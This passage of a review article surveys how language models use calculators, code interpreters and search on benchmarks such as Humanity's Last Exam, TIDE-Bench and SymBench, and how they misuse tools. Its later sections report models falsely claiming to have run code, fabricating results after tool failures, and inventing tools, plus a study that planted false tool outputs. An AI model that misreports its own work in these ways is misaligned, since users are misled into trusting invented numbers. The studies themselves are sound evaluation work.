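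After the corrections, some errors remained that a calculator would not fix. In one question from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol had tools and correctly found three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128. The correct answer was their sum, 192, but in all four attempts the model added their reciprocals. In another question, about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model used the centre of mass to work out where the fragments land. This method works only if all the fragments land at the same moment, which does not follow from the question.

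### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

The complete Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Developers often publish two scores for it, one with tools and one without. The trade magazine R&D World (2026) collected these pairs from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic document and OpenAI's launch material:

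| Model | No tools | With tools | Tool gain, in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |

(A non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no such pair for a Gemini model, or for the newest Claude and GPT models.)

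On 2,500 questions, even the smallest of these gains is about 138 questions, too many to be luck. But it is hard to tell how much of the gains came from calculation. According to the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, which summarizes Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview, the tools included code execution, web search and a program for reading web pages. The model could also work through up to three million tokens, with software condensing the earlier text every 50,000 tokens. Its 7.9-point gain therefore combines the effects of calculation, looking things up and possibly a much longer working time. R&D World's table lists the other models only as "with tools", so it is unclear how much their setups differed.

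Many of the questions test specialized knowledge, so a model may only need to find the right article. This is a legitimate benefit of search that Python could not have provided. Search can also find the answer to the test question itself, because people discuss the questions online and research papers reprint them. For example, the paper by Ansari and colleagues contains the complete question about the four stars, the official answer and the correct one. A model that searches for a phrase from the question could find both answers.

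Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 read all the transcripts to look for answers taken from such sources, and it marked confirmed cases as wrong. Leaks on unknown sites can still raise the score, and marking leaked answers wrong can lower it, since the model might have solved some of those questions by itself.

When the answer key is wrong, a tool that finds the leaked answer raises a model's score more than one that helps it work out the correct answer. A model that copies −√2 for the stars gets the point, and one that correctly calculates 2 − √2 does not. This could affect many questions. Ansari and colleagues cite an audit by the research organization FutureHouse, which estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are probably wrong.

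A newer version, HLE-Diamond, would allow a better comparison. It has 1,000 refined questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs it only without tools, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A second run on the reasoning half, with Python but no internet access, would show how much calculation adds to the score.

Some other recent science tests have no scores without the tool, because every model gets it. CritPt v2, the CritPt team's correction of its original challenges, gives models Python without internet access and up to 50 turns. Seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 challenges in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis now leaves those 30 out of its overall index of model ability. As with ArXivMath, the problems and the tools changed together, so comparing the old and new scores does not show how much the tools helped.

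Terminal-Bench-Science extends this kind of testing beyond physics, with 70 tasks from the life, physical, earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. Models complete all of them by typing commands on a computer. A model without tools could hardly begin the tasks that involve processing data files, so its score would be weak evidence of how well it understands the science. A more useful comparison for biology or engineering would test models on self-contained problems, like those in CritPt, with and without Python. SciBench made a similar comparison for textbook chemistry in 2023, but the models it tested are now far out of date.

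## Do computation tools help with questions of fact?

Many science problems need a fact before any calculation can start. To find the mass of the chlorine in Davis and Aaronson's prism, for example, GPT-4 needed the freezing point of mercury, −38.83°C. A model can recall such a value from its training, or take it from curated data such as Wolfram Alpha's or from documents it finds by searching. Without network access, a Python interpreter mostly has to use values the model types in.

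A model's memory is often good enough for well-known values. On the zinc and salt problem, Davis and Aaronson found that GPT-4 without plug-ins recalled all the physical constants correctly. Obscure facts are harder to judge. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models from three families write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and other web sources. The sources supported 68.4% of the sampled claims, contradicted about 1%, and didn't settle 30.5%. The unsettled claims could be rare knowledge or plausible inventions.

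### A wrong latitude

One of the 2023 problems is to find the area of the flat triangle, cutting through the Earth, that connects Buenos Aires, Cincinnati and Delhi. The answer is about 41.1 million square kilometres. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 wrote code that placed Buenos Aires at 34.6° north instead of south, which is in the Atlantic, east of Bermuda. The code also measured the triangle on the Earth's curved surface. It returned 19,745,222.932407066 square kilometres, an answer given to the nearest ten square centimetres.

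With the correct latitude for Buenos Aires, the curved triangle covers about 116 million square kilometres, so the missing minus sign alone made the result almost six times too small. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter got 116 million, but then multiplied it by a million in an unnecessary unit conversion. With the correct formula for the flat triangle, the wrong latitude would have given 11.8 million instead of 41.1 million. The software calculates to many decimal places even when its inputs are wrong. Wolfram's software can look up a city's coordinates by name, but GPT-4 typed them into its code.

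### Counting eclipses

Davis also asked how many total eclipses of the Moon there were between Jules Verne's death and Neil Armstrong's moon landing. Answering this takes two dates (24 March 1905 and 20 July 1969), a reliable list of eclipses, and a count. Davis and Aaronson used Wikipedia's list, which has 52 total eclipses in that period, from February 1906 to October 1968.

With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 got both dates right but answered 1. It had applied the function Length to the output of a function called TotalLunarEclipse for that range of dates. Davis and Aaronson labelled this attempt "completely lost" and found it hard to guess what went wrong. One likely explanation is that Wolfram Language has a function called LunarEclipse but none called TotalLunarEclipse. The language leaves a call to an unknown function unevaluated, and Length then counts the items inside its brackets. The only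 item was the range of dates, so the answer probably had nothing to do with eclipses.

With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 also got both dates right, but it gave no count and referred the user to NASA's eclipse catalogue. Its answer gave the rate of total lunar eclipses as roughly two a year, which would make nearly 130 in 64 years. The true rate is about four in five years. Python could have calculated the eclipses from the orbits of the Earth and the Moon, but only with an astronomy library and accurate orbital data.

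In Davis's 2024 retest, o1-preview also got the dates of Verne's death and the moon landing right, but the eclipse dates it listed did not match NASA's catalogue. A program could have counted those dates perfectly and still returned a wrong answer, because the models lacked a correct list of eclipses. Counting is the only part of the question that needs a computation tool, and it is the easiest part.

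### Forty calls for one war

Curated data only helps if the model can find the right entry. In *"Calculation-Free" Science Problems*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) had GPT-4 sort eleven events and periods by duration, and then by starting date. GPT-4 queried Wolfram Alpha for the dates of the Hundred Years' War (usually given as 1337 to 1453), and Wolfram Alpha returned a "Capetian-Plantagenet rivalry" that lasted from 1159 to 1259.

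This did not affect the order in the first question. GPT-4 took the war to have lasted 100 years instead of 116, but either length falls between those of Queen Victoria's reign and legal slavery in what is now the United States. On the second question, GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times with different wordings, kept getting the rivalry, and never produced an answer. When the next question asked for the same events by ending date, it gave 1337 to 1453 from memory without calling Wolfram Alpha. On a question about distances from the *Mona Lisa*, GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha stopped without an answer after 35 calls, while GPT-4 with Code Interpreter called no tool and put 98% of the pairs in the right order.

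A computation tool can still be useful once the model has the facts. To sort eight people by how far they were born from Chopin's birthplace, GPT-4 recalled the coordinates and used Python to calculate the distances. It got a perfect score, as it did when Wolfram Alpha supplied both the coordinates and the distances. But GPT-4 did all the sorting itself. On the question about ending dates, GPT-4 with Code Interpreter had every date right, yet it put only 25% of the pairs in order.

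### TIDE-Bench: mathematics and facts with the same tools

TIDE-Bench, which Li and colleagues published in May 2026, tests the same models on mathematics and on factual questions, with and without tools. The models could call Python up to five times per question and a search tool up to three times. The mathematical sets are GSM8K, MATH and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Among the factual sets, SimpleQA has questions about single facts, such as when the Philippine politician Sara Duterte left her party, while each HotpotQA question requires several facts. SQuAD v2 includes questions that the model has to recognize as unanswerable. Each set has 500 questions, and another language model judged the answers.

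These are the tool gains in percentage points, with the average number of tool calls per question:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Omni-MATH | SimpleQA | HotpotQA | SQuAD v2 | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −2.8 | −1.8 | +5.0 | +35.2 | +10.2 | −5.4 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.0 | −2.2 | +1.4 | +12.6 | +1.6 | −6.2 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | −1.8 | −8.8 | −2.8 | +39.2 | +3.2 | −8.4 | 0.54 |
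| GPT-4o | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.0 | +30.8 | +4.6 | −8.0 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 | −0.8 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +9.6 | −6.4 | +2.4 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −8.4 | −5.8 | −9.2 | +1.4 | 0.01 |
| Search-R1 | −14.2 | −2.8 | +3.4 | +62.8 | +23.2 | −32.6 | 2.11 |
| Tool-Star | −0.2 | −2.2 | −3.8 | +22.6 | +5.6 | −2.2 | 1.15 |
| Average | −3.3 | −2.4 | −0.6 | +25.9 | +4.1 | −7.4 | 0.72 |

(Search-R1 and Tool-Star are models specially trained to use tools.)

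The only large average gain was on SimpleQA, and it came from search. The models searched 0.94 times per SimpleQA question and called Python only 0.02 times. TIDE-Bench is good evidence that looking things up helps with simple factual questions, but it hardly tests whether running code does. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, is meant to be run without tools because it measures memory.

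The more often a GPT model searched, the more it gained on SimpleQA. On the factual sets, GPT-4o searched about once per question, GPT-5 about once every two questions and GPT-5.4 about once every 60. With tools, the accuracy of GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, rose from 42.4% to 73.2% on SimpleQA, compared with 60.6% for GPT-5 and 40.4% for GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 made too few tool calls for bad search results or faulty code to explain its losses. It made about 36 calls in all 3,000 questions, but got 117 fewer answers right on Omni-MATH, SimpleQA and HotpotQA combined when tools were available. The prompt is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues made every model request tools with the same typed tags, instead of the function-calling interface that OpenAI's models normally use. This treats all the models alike, but it may be why GPT-5.4 rarely called tools. The result is therefore weak evidence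 of how GPT-5.4 performs with its usual tools.

In mathematics, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 had little room to improve on GSM8K and MATH, where they already scored between 94% and 99% without tools. The best score without tools on Omni-MATH was only 68.4%, but the average still didn't rise when tools were added. This is more surprising because most models could write up to 4,096 tokens with tools and only 2,048 without, which should have favoured the tools. Li and colleagues nevertheless call the two settings matched. They conclude that running code helps only if the model first turns the problem into a correct program. Some tool calls were also redundant. When asked how many whole numbers have a square root between 2 and 3.5, Qwen3-4B listed all eight in words and then used Python to count them again.

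On MATH and Omni-MATH, the models used fewer tokens on average with tools, because short Python programs replaced some of the written reasoning. HotpotQA had the largest increase in tokens, for an average gain of only 4.1 points, since the models still had to combine what they found. On SQuAD v2, Li and colleagues suspect that search results led models to answer questions that have no answer. More than half of the average loss there comes from Search-R1, whose score fell from 54.6% to 22.0%.

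TIDE-Bench also scores how economically a model uses its tools:

tool efficiency = average of q/c over the questions with at least one call

Here c is the number of calls and, for these six sets, q is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer after two calls therefore counts half. The measure ignores questions on which the model made no call, so failing to search when it should does not lower a model's score. Search-R1, which gained the most on SimpleQA, has the lowest efficiency (0.19), while GPT-5.4 scores 0.37. A second measure is whether the tool's output supports the final answer. The output supported 64% of answers on SimpleQA but only 26% on Omni-MATH.

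Two further tasks were run only with tools, so their scores can't be used to measure how much tools help. In the first, models plan a small scientific experiment using search and Python. GPT-5.4 scored 4.8 out of 5 and GPT-5 scored 4.7, while no other model scored above 3.1. In the second, models serve an online shop's customers using tools for stock, orders, policies and prices. Qwen3-32B scored highest, with 4.5 out of 5, and GPT-4o scored lowest, with 1.6.

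### Looking up official statistics

Statistics are a harder test of factual accuracy because many figures are similar and official agencies revise them. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund asked ChatGPT for a table of G7 growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the Fund's *World Economic Outlook*. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), ChatGPT was right 34% of the time when they made the request ten times in one conversation, and 17% of the time when they made it in ten separate conversations. When they loaded the publication and asked five times in one conversation, accuracy was 14%. (These are presumably shares of the 56 figures in each table, since ten requests can't be 34% correct.) Five requests are too few to show that loading the document reduced accuracy, but it didn't solve the problem.

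*StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) calls such figures "dangerously 'reasonable'" because nothing about them looks wrong. In the paper's own system, the language model writes a query to an official database, which returns the published number. According to the paper, this retrieves the exact figure every time. But the model still has to choose the right series, and an exact figure from the wrong series would be no better than Wolfram Alpha's dates for the Hundred Years' War.

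An older test measured the gain from curated data more directly. In *Knowing When to Ask*, the Google researchers Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected versions of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, to Data Commons, a large collection of public statistics. VentureBeat reports that accuracy on 101 statistical questions rose from between 5% and 17% to about 58% with the better of two methods. This large gain includes the effect of extra training, and current models would probably score higher without the data than Gemma did.

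Web search has trouble with statistics that few pages contain. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a trial in which chatbots and search tools had to give the quarterly change in the UK's GDP for 1973. Most got it wrong, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*. The trial used only this question, which was chosen because the data are older than the web.

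A non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no controlled test that compares memory, curated data, web search and code on the same numerical questions. The tools should work best together. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) instructs the model to search Wikipedia for names, dates and other facts, to use Python for calculations, and to search first when a question needs both.

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tests a similar combination, with programs that fetch data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Of its 30 requests, 17 need a calculation after the lookup, such as the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. Every request names the dataset, but the model still has to select the right figures from it. The reference answers come from copies of the data saved on 31 August 2026, while the models' programs query the live database.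 A correct program could fail because Eurostat had revised a number, so a check after each run confirms that the live data still match the saved copy.

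## How do models misuse tools?

A model can misuse a tool even when the tool works correctly. It may call the tool unnecessarily or fail to call it when it should. It may also write a poor program, ignore a correct result, or report a calculation that it never ran. Davis and Aaronson found several of these errors in GPT-4's transcripts in 2023. Later studies have counted such errors, mostly in small open-weight models, and some have tried to correct them.

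### Unnecessary and missing calls

In a 2024 AIME problem, Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers come up, and the grand prize if all four do. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. Of the 210 possible draws, 90 match exactly two of her numbers, 24 match three and one matches all four, so the probability is 1/115. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked this out in words, went over it again, and then called Python to count the same cases.

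Models sometimes write down an answer before they use a tool. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this confirmatory tool use in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested 13 open-weight models with Python, web search or both. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote down an answer before calling Python in 81% of its solutions.

To measure what such calls cost, Su and colleagues look at more than the number of tokens. A language model can read a long text in one go, but it writes one token at a time, and for each new token it has to load stored data about all the text so far. Tool calls add to this. While the tool runs, the server may discard the stored data, and the model then has to read everything again. Their measure, prefill token equivalents (PTE), expresses the total cost in units of reading one token:

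PTE = Σ (Lᵢ + γ · Lᵢ · Wᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the length of the text when turn i begins, Wᵢ is the number of tokens the model writes in that turn, and γ is a constant that depends on the model and the chip. For Qwen3-32B on an Nvidia H100 chip, γ is 0.002.

Suppose this model reads a problem of 500 tokens and reasons for 5,000. If it then answers in 200 tokens, the PTE is 5,700. If it first calls Python, gets back 100 tokens and then answers, it has to reread 5,600 tokens, which raises the PTE to 13,340. On a busy server, PTE closely followed running time (a correlation of 0.93), while the number of tokens the model wrote did not.

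But the formula uses the text's length at the start of each turn throughout that turn, and in this example the text grows elevenfold while the model reasons. Updating the length after every token gives the long reasoning a much higher score, so the final check adds only about 17%. PTE can therefore greatly overstate how wasteful a late tool call is.

Su and colleagues describe four wasteful patterns and give figures for each in the setting where it stood out most, so these are not typical rates:

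| Pattern | Model and test | Share of solutions | Cost relative to other solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming an answer already reached | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, MATH500 | 81% | 1.77 times |
| Mixing search and Python | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, WebInstruct-Verified | 59% | 2.42 times |
| Using an unfamiliar tool badly | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 33% | 2.15 times |
| Sending calls in the wrong format | Tongyi-DeepResearch, SimpleQA | 100% | – |

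Qwen3-235B-Instruct made 1.02 calls per MATH500 problem on average, so most of the other solutions probably called Python too, only earlier. The factor of 1.77 therefore mainly reflects the difference between long and short reasoning before the call, rather than the overhead of one extra call, and harder problems would lead to longer reasoning anyway. The model may also have made some of the confirming calls because it was told to. The one system prompt that Su and colleagues print, for a different test, requires the model to verify all calculations with Python before it answers. Su and colleagues measure the overhead of confirming calls but not how often they revealed a mistake, and such a call is only wasted if the answer was already right.

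Mixing tools isn't necessarily an error, since many WebInstruct-Verified questions need both a fact and a calculation. Su and colleagues call it inefficient because DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus made 6.8 calls per question and got 43.6% right, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct made 1.4 calls and got 47.0% right. But these are different models, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek would have done as well without switching between tools.

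Models often make mistakes with unfamiliar tools. The Qwen2.5 models often wrote programs that didn't print their result, so Python returned nothing. Tongyi-DeepResearch had learned to call a tool named "search" with a list of queries, and its calls failed if the tool had a different name or took a single query. It scored 4.8% on SimpleQA, where the other twelve models scored between 38% and 93%.

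Calls that a model should have made but didn't are harder to count, because somebody first has to decide which problems needed a tool. How often a model calls a tool depends heavily on how it has to request one. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs when it had to type the request as part of its text, and in 93.5% when it used its built-in function calling. Switching to built-in function calling is therefore an easy way to reduce missing calls, though the comparison covers only one model. The result also makes it more plausible that GPT-5.4 hardly called any tools in TIDE-Bench because it had to type its requests in tags.

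A developer can also simply tell a model to use code, which prevents missed tool calls but leads to unnecessary ones. The ASyMOB results suggest that such an instruction can help a weak model but hurt a stronger one.

### What good programs have in common

Programs that crash, as in the SageMath study, are the easiest failures to notice. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues looked for subtler differences between models that use a code interpreter well and models that don't. They tested three models of similar size on SymBench, a set of symbolic puzzles. Qwen3-8B solved 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 36.2% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10.3%. A larger model then searched the solutions for four behaviours: splitting the problem into steps, checking intermediate results, working backwards from the goal, and abandoning an approach that has failed.

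All three models split problems into steps. Qwen3-8B also checked results and worked backwards in at least 96% of its solutions, more often than the other two. It abandoned a failed approach in 44% of them, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5 and 7% for Llama. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that these habits caused the better scores.

A training experiment tests this more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote example solutions so that they displayed the four habits. Each model first imitated these solutions and then went through reinforcement learning with a code interpreter. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500:

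| Model | Standard training | Training with the four habits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 65.6% |

The gain of 1.2 points could easily be chance, since the AIME sets are so small. Qwen3-8B, which already had the habits, lost more than eight points. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suspect that imitation replaced its long solutions with much shorter ones. The rewritten examples did help in the imitation stage when they used a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers had not yet trained to reason. So the method may teach useful habits to a model that lacks them, but overwrite better ones that a model already has.

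They also tried to change the habits without training. Each time a model was about to stop reasoning and write its program, they inserted a word such as "let", "check" or "wait" to make it continue. The effect on one model did not predict the effect on another. Inserting "let" twice raised Qwen3-8B's score on optimization puzzles from 20.0% to 23.2% and its mathematics score from 28.9% to 30.1%, but "wait" did not raise its score in any of the six categories. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, "let" lowered the score in five of the six categories, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved in all six with each of the three words.

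Hwang and colleagues trained the model THINC-4B to reason almost entirely in code, partly because a model that calculates in words may make a mistake and copy the wrong number into its next program.

The best comparison is with ASTER-4B, which alternates between words and code, started from the same Qwen3 model and went through similar training. On five sets of competition problems, THINC-4B averaged 78.1% with 6.1 tool calls per problem, while ASTER-4B averaged 73.8% with 11.1. THINC-4B led by 9.5 points on AIME 2024 and 7.2 on AIME 2026, but only by one or two on the other three sets. It probably needs fewer calls, but its lead in accuracy is uncertain because each average has a margin of error of more than four points.

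Hwang and colleagues also report that 99.2% of THINC-4B's final answers appear somewhere in the output of its programs, compared with 88.4% for ReTool-32B, the next highest. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in code. It shows that the model rarely relies on its own arithmetic alone, but an answer would also appear in the output if the model had already worked it out and only used a program to check it.

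Moving the reasoning into code did not stop THINC-4B from repeatedly checking an answer it already had, even in its showcase solution. The problem asks how many whole numbers up to 100 are equal to a + b + ab for two different positive whole numbers a and b. Adding 1 gives (a + 1)(b + 1), so a number n qualifies if n + 1 is a product of two different numbers greater than 1. This fails only when n + 1 is a prime (26 cases) or the square of a prime (4, 9, 25 and 49), which leaves 70. THINC-4B wrote a short loop that printed 70, then wrote four more programs that checked this answer in different ways.

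THINC-4B also recovered well from crashes. When its first three programs all crashed, it still reached the right answer about two-thirds of the time. After five crashes it did so 33.3% of the time, though that figure may rest on only a few cases. ASTER-4B reached the right answer 52.1% of the time after one crash and 18.5% after five. The two models crash on different sets of problems, which could explain part of the difference.

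Models still make reasoning errors when they write better programs. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) found in *From Proof to Program* that when models use Python, their errors shift from arithmetic towards faulty logic and unjustified assumptions.

### Ignoring a correct result

One model gave a wrong answer even though its own program had returned the right one. The problem concerned the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The model reasoned its way to 18, ran a program that returned 17, and answered 18. The square of the distance is x² + (½x² − 9)². Writing u for x² turns this into u²/4 − 8u + 81, which has a minimum of 17 at u = 16.

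*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions by models trained to use Python. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the solving model's reasoning contradicted the program's output, and in more than half of those contradictions the model stuck to its own reasoning. Sometimes that was sensible, because the program was wrong. But for each of four models on each of four test sets, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct output.

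Their remedy needs no training. It uses the model's confidence in the program it has just written:

C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

The program has n tokens, and pᵢ is the probability of the model's top choice for the i-th. Extra software then inserts a sentence, worded as the model's own thought, to believe the result if C is at least 0.96, or to reconsider the code or the reasoning if C is lower. For example, a model might write a 100-token program in which it is certain of all but a few tokens and gives its top choice for each of those a probability of 50%. The program passes with five such tokens, when C is 0.966, but fails with six, when C is 0.959.

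Xu, Ji and colleagues tried this on eight open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points. ReTool-32B gained the most, going from 61.7% to 69.2%. For the four 7B models, between 40% and 66% of the average gain came from one test, Minerva, where SimpleTIR-7B went from 30.1% to 46.7%. On MATH500, the same four models gained only one to three points.

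The confidence score seems informative. Accuracy fell when the threshold was very high, and also when it was so low that the model always received the first sentence. Xu, Ji and colleagues appear to have chosen the threshold of 0.96 using the same five tests on which they report results, although any value from 0.93 to 0.98 worked about as well. They also tried three of the models on AIME 2025, which was not among the five tests, and those models gained 4.4 to 6.7 points, or one to two problems out of 30.

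C measures how confident the model is in its code, not whether the code is right. The entropy program that stops after a thousand terms is ordinary Python, so a model could write it with high confidence and then follow the advice to believe its output, 2.348.

Models overlook correct results in other tasks too. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), models had to work out what a given program would do. Access to a tool fixed 58% of their computation errors. In some of the remaining cases, the tool calculated the right value but the model didn't use it in its reasoning.

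### Believing a wrong result

Models can also trust a tool too much. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models 300 short calculations such as 9 × (20 + 7), together with the output of a broken calculator. The output had a wrong digit, a wrong sign, or digits added or missing. In some runs the prompt warned that the tool could be wrong and asked the model to verify the result. These are the shares of correct answers:

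| Model | No warning | Warning | Step by step, no warning | Step by step, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 53% | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 82% | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 16% | 14% | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 76% | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 84% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

Models scored up to 47 points lower with a broken calculator than with no calculator, so they were copying wrong answers to problems they could solve. Warning models about the calculator helped all of them except Command-R without step-by-step reasoning, and it helped GPT-3.5 most. GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 resisted most of the errors even without the warning.

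False tool results still mislead newer models. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems and secretly changed the result of one tool call in each run. When the tools worked, both models solved every problem that could be graded. With one false result and no checking step, Haiku got 72.4% right and Sonnet 81.5%.

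Three remedies were tested. The first required the model to review its work before its answer counted. The second let it ask a fresh copy of itself to check a result. The third offered a check by a different method, such as substituting a root back into the equation.

| Correct answers after one false result | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No checking step | 21 of 29 | 22 of 27 |
| Required review | 28 of 28 | 27 of 27 |
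| Optional check by a fresh copy | 23 of 29 | 20 of 25 |
| Optional check by another method | 23 of 29 | 22 of 26 |

The optional checks did little because the models seldom used them. The models called the fresh copy in 7 of 54 runs and the other method in 19 of 55. The final answer was right in 25 of these 26 runs. This doesn't prove that the checks are that effective, since a model may call one mainly when a result already looks odd.

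The tool returned only one root, 8, for x² − 11x + 24 = 0. A quadratic equation usually has two, so during a required review Haiku factored the expression and found the other root, 3. The review also led each model to treat a correct result as suspect in 1 of 31 runs, but this did not reduce accuracy.

The perfect score overstates how well the review works. Only one call in each run was false, so a model could get the true value by repeating the call, which happened in 11 of the 55 reviewed runs. A tool with a permanent fault would repeat its error. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool, which is when a false result is easiest to spot. On a problem that needs a million steps, the model has little to compare the result with. The sample is small as well. For Sonnet, the review changed the outcome of five paired problems, all for the better, which gives a p-value of 0.0625.

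Su and colleagues would probably count many of these reviews as waste, since the model already has an answer when it starts checking. But here, checking caught every planted error. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the results are wrong.

The findings of too little trust and too much trust are compatible, because the studies used different models and problems, and their prompts probably had different effects. Xu, Ji and colleagues told the SimpleTIR models that they could choose whether to believe a program's result. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi told their models to use tools rather than do arithmetic or algebra by hand. Each instruction encourages the kind of error that the study found. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same model with the same prompt.

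### Inventing tools and tool calls

A model may also try to use a tool that doesn't exist. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 296 tools and two requests for each. In the first, the user asks the model to use a named tool, for example to look up a restaurant's address, but the model has no tools. In the second, the model has one tool that can't do the job, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both cases, the model should say that the necessary tool is missing. Another language model judged whether the tested model instead made up a tool or misused the one it had.

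Yin and colleagues compared versions of four models that reason less or more before they answer. These are the shares of responses with an invented or misused tool:

| Model | No tool, less reasoning | No tool, more reasoning | Unsuitable tool, less reasoning | Unsuitable tool, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
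| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

The rate is higher with more reasoning in every row, but some rows are better evidence than others. The first two compare ordinary models with ones that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. That training changed much more than the amount of reasoning, and the distilled Qwen model started from a mathematics model, not the ordinary model it is compared with. The Qwen3 rows are fairer because they compare the same model with reasoning turned on and off. Without any tool, Qwen3-8B went from about 12 inventions to 16, which could be chance. The only large increase in these two rows was for Qwen3-8B with an unsuitable tool.

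To separate reasoning from other effects of training, Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools. One called tools directly, while the other had to write out its thoughts first.

| Version | Invents a tool when it has none | Misuses or invents when the tool is unsuitable | Score on real tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
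| Trained to call directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think, then call | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step drives the increase. But the version that thinks first, whose rate jumped to 90.2%, also learned far more about using tools. Its score rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other version. Perhaps any model that learns to rely on tools this much will also try to use them when they are missing. Comparing the two versions at the same score would help to decide between these explanations. In favour of the reasoning explanation, training the model on GSM8K, whose word problems involve no tools, also raised the rate.

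The prompts could add to the problem. In the test with an unsuitable tool, the reasoning model's prompt includes an instruction to think and then make a function call, so a model that follows it will fail. This can't explain the 90.2% in the test without tools, where the prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant.

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that thinks first. Telling it not to use any tool that the prompt doesn't provide lowered the rate at which it invented tools from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses, a method called direct preference optimization, lowered that rate to 55.8%, but also lowered the model's score on real tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. The model was still better with tools than before any training, but it also still invented them more often.

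In ordinary use, people are more likely to encounter a model that falsely claims to have run code. Transluce, a research organization, reported in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code it had no way to run. For a user who asked for a calculation, this is worse than an honest guess because the false claim gives them a reason to trust the number.

Some fabricated tool use is caused by the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* examined the wrong answers of 13 models and found fabricated tool use in between 0% (GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B) and 42.5% (Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B) of them. The proprietary models had 469 wrong runs with no completed tool call, and in 462 of these the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same response. The software checked for a final answer first, so it ended the run before the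 tool could start. The answer then contained the result that the model expected from the tool.

A developer can prevent this by stopping the model as soon as it has written a request. Built-in function calling should also help. But neither measure stops a model from making up a result after a call fails. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests this mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave values that its tools had not returned. In six of the eight kinds of failure tested, the tool reports its status as "ok", so only the content shows that something is wrong.

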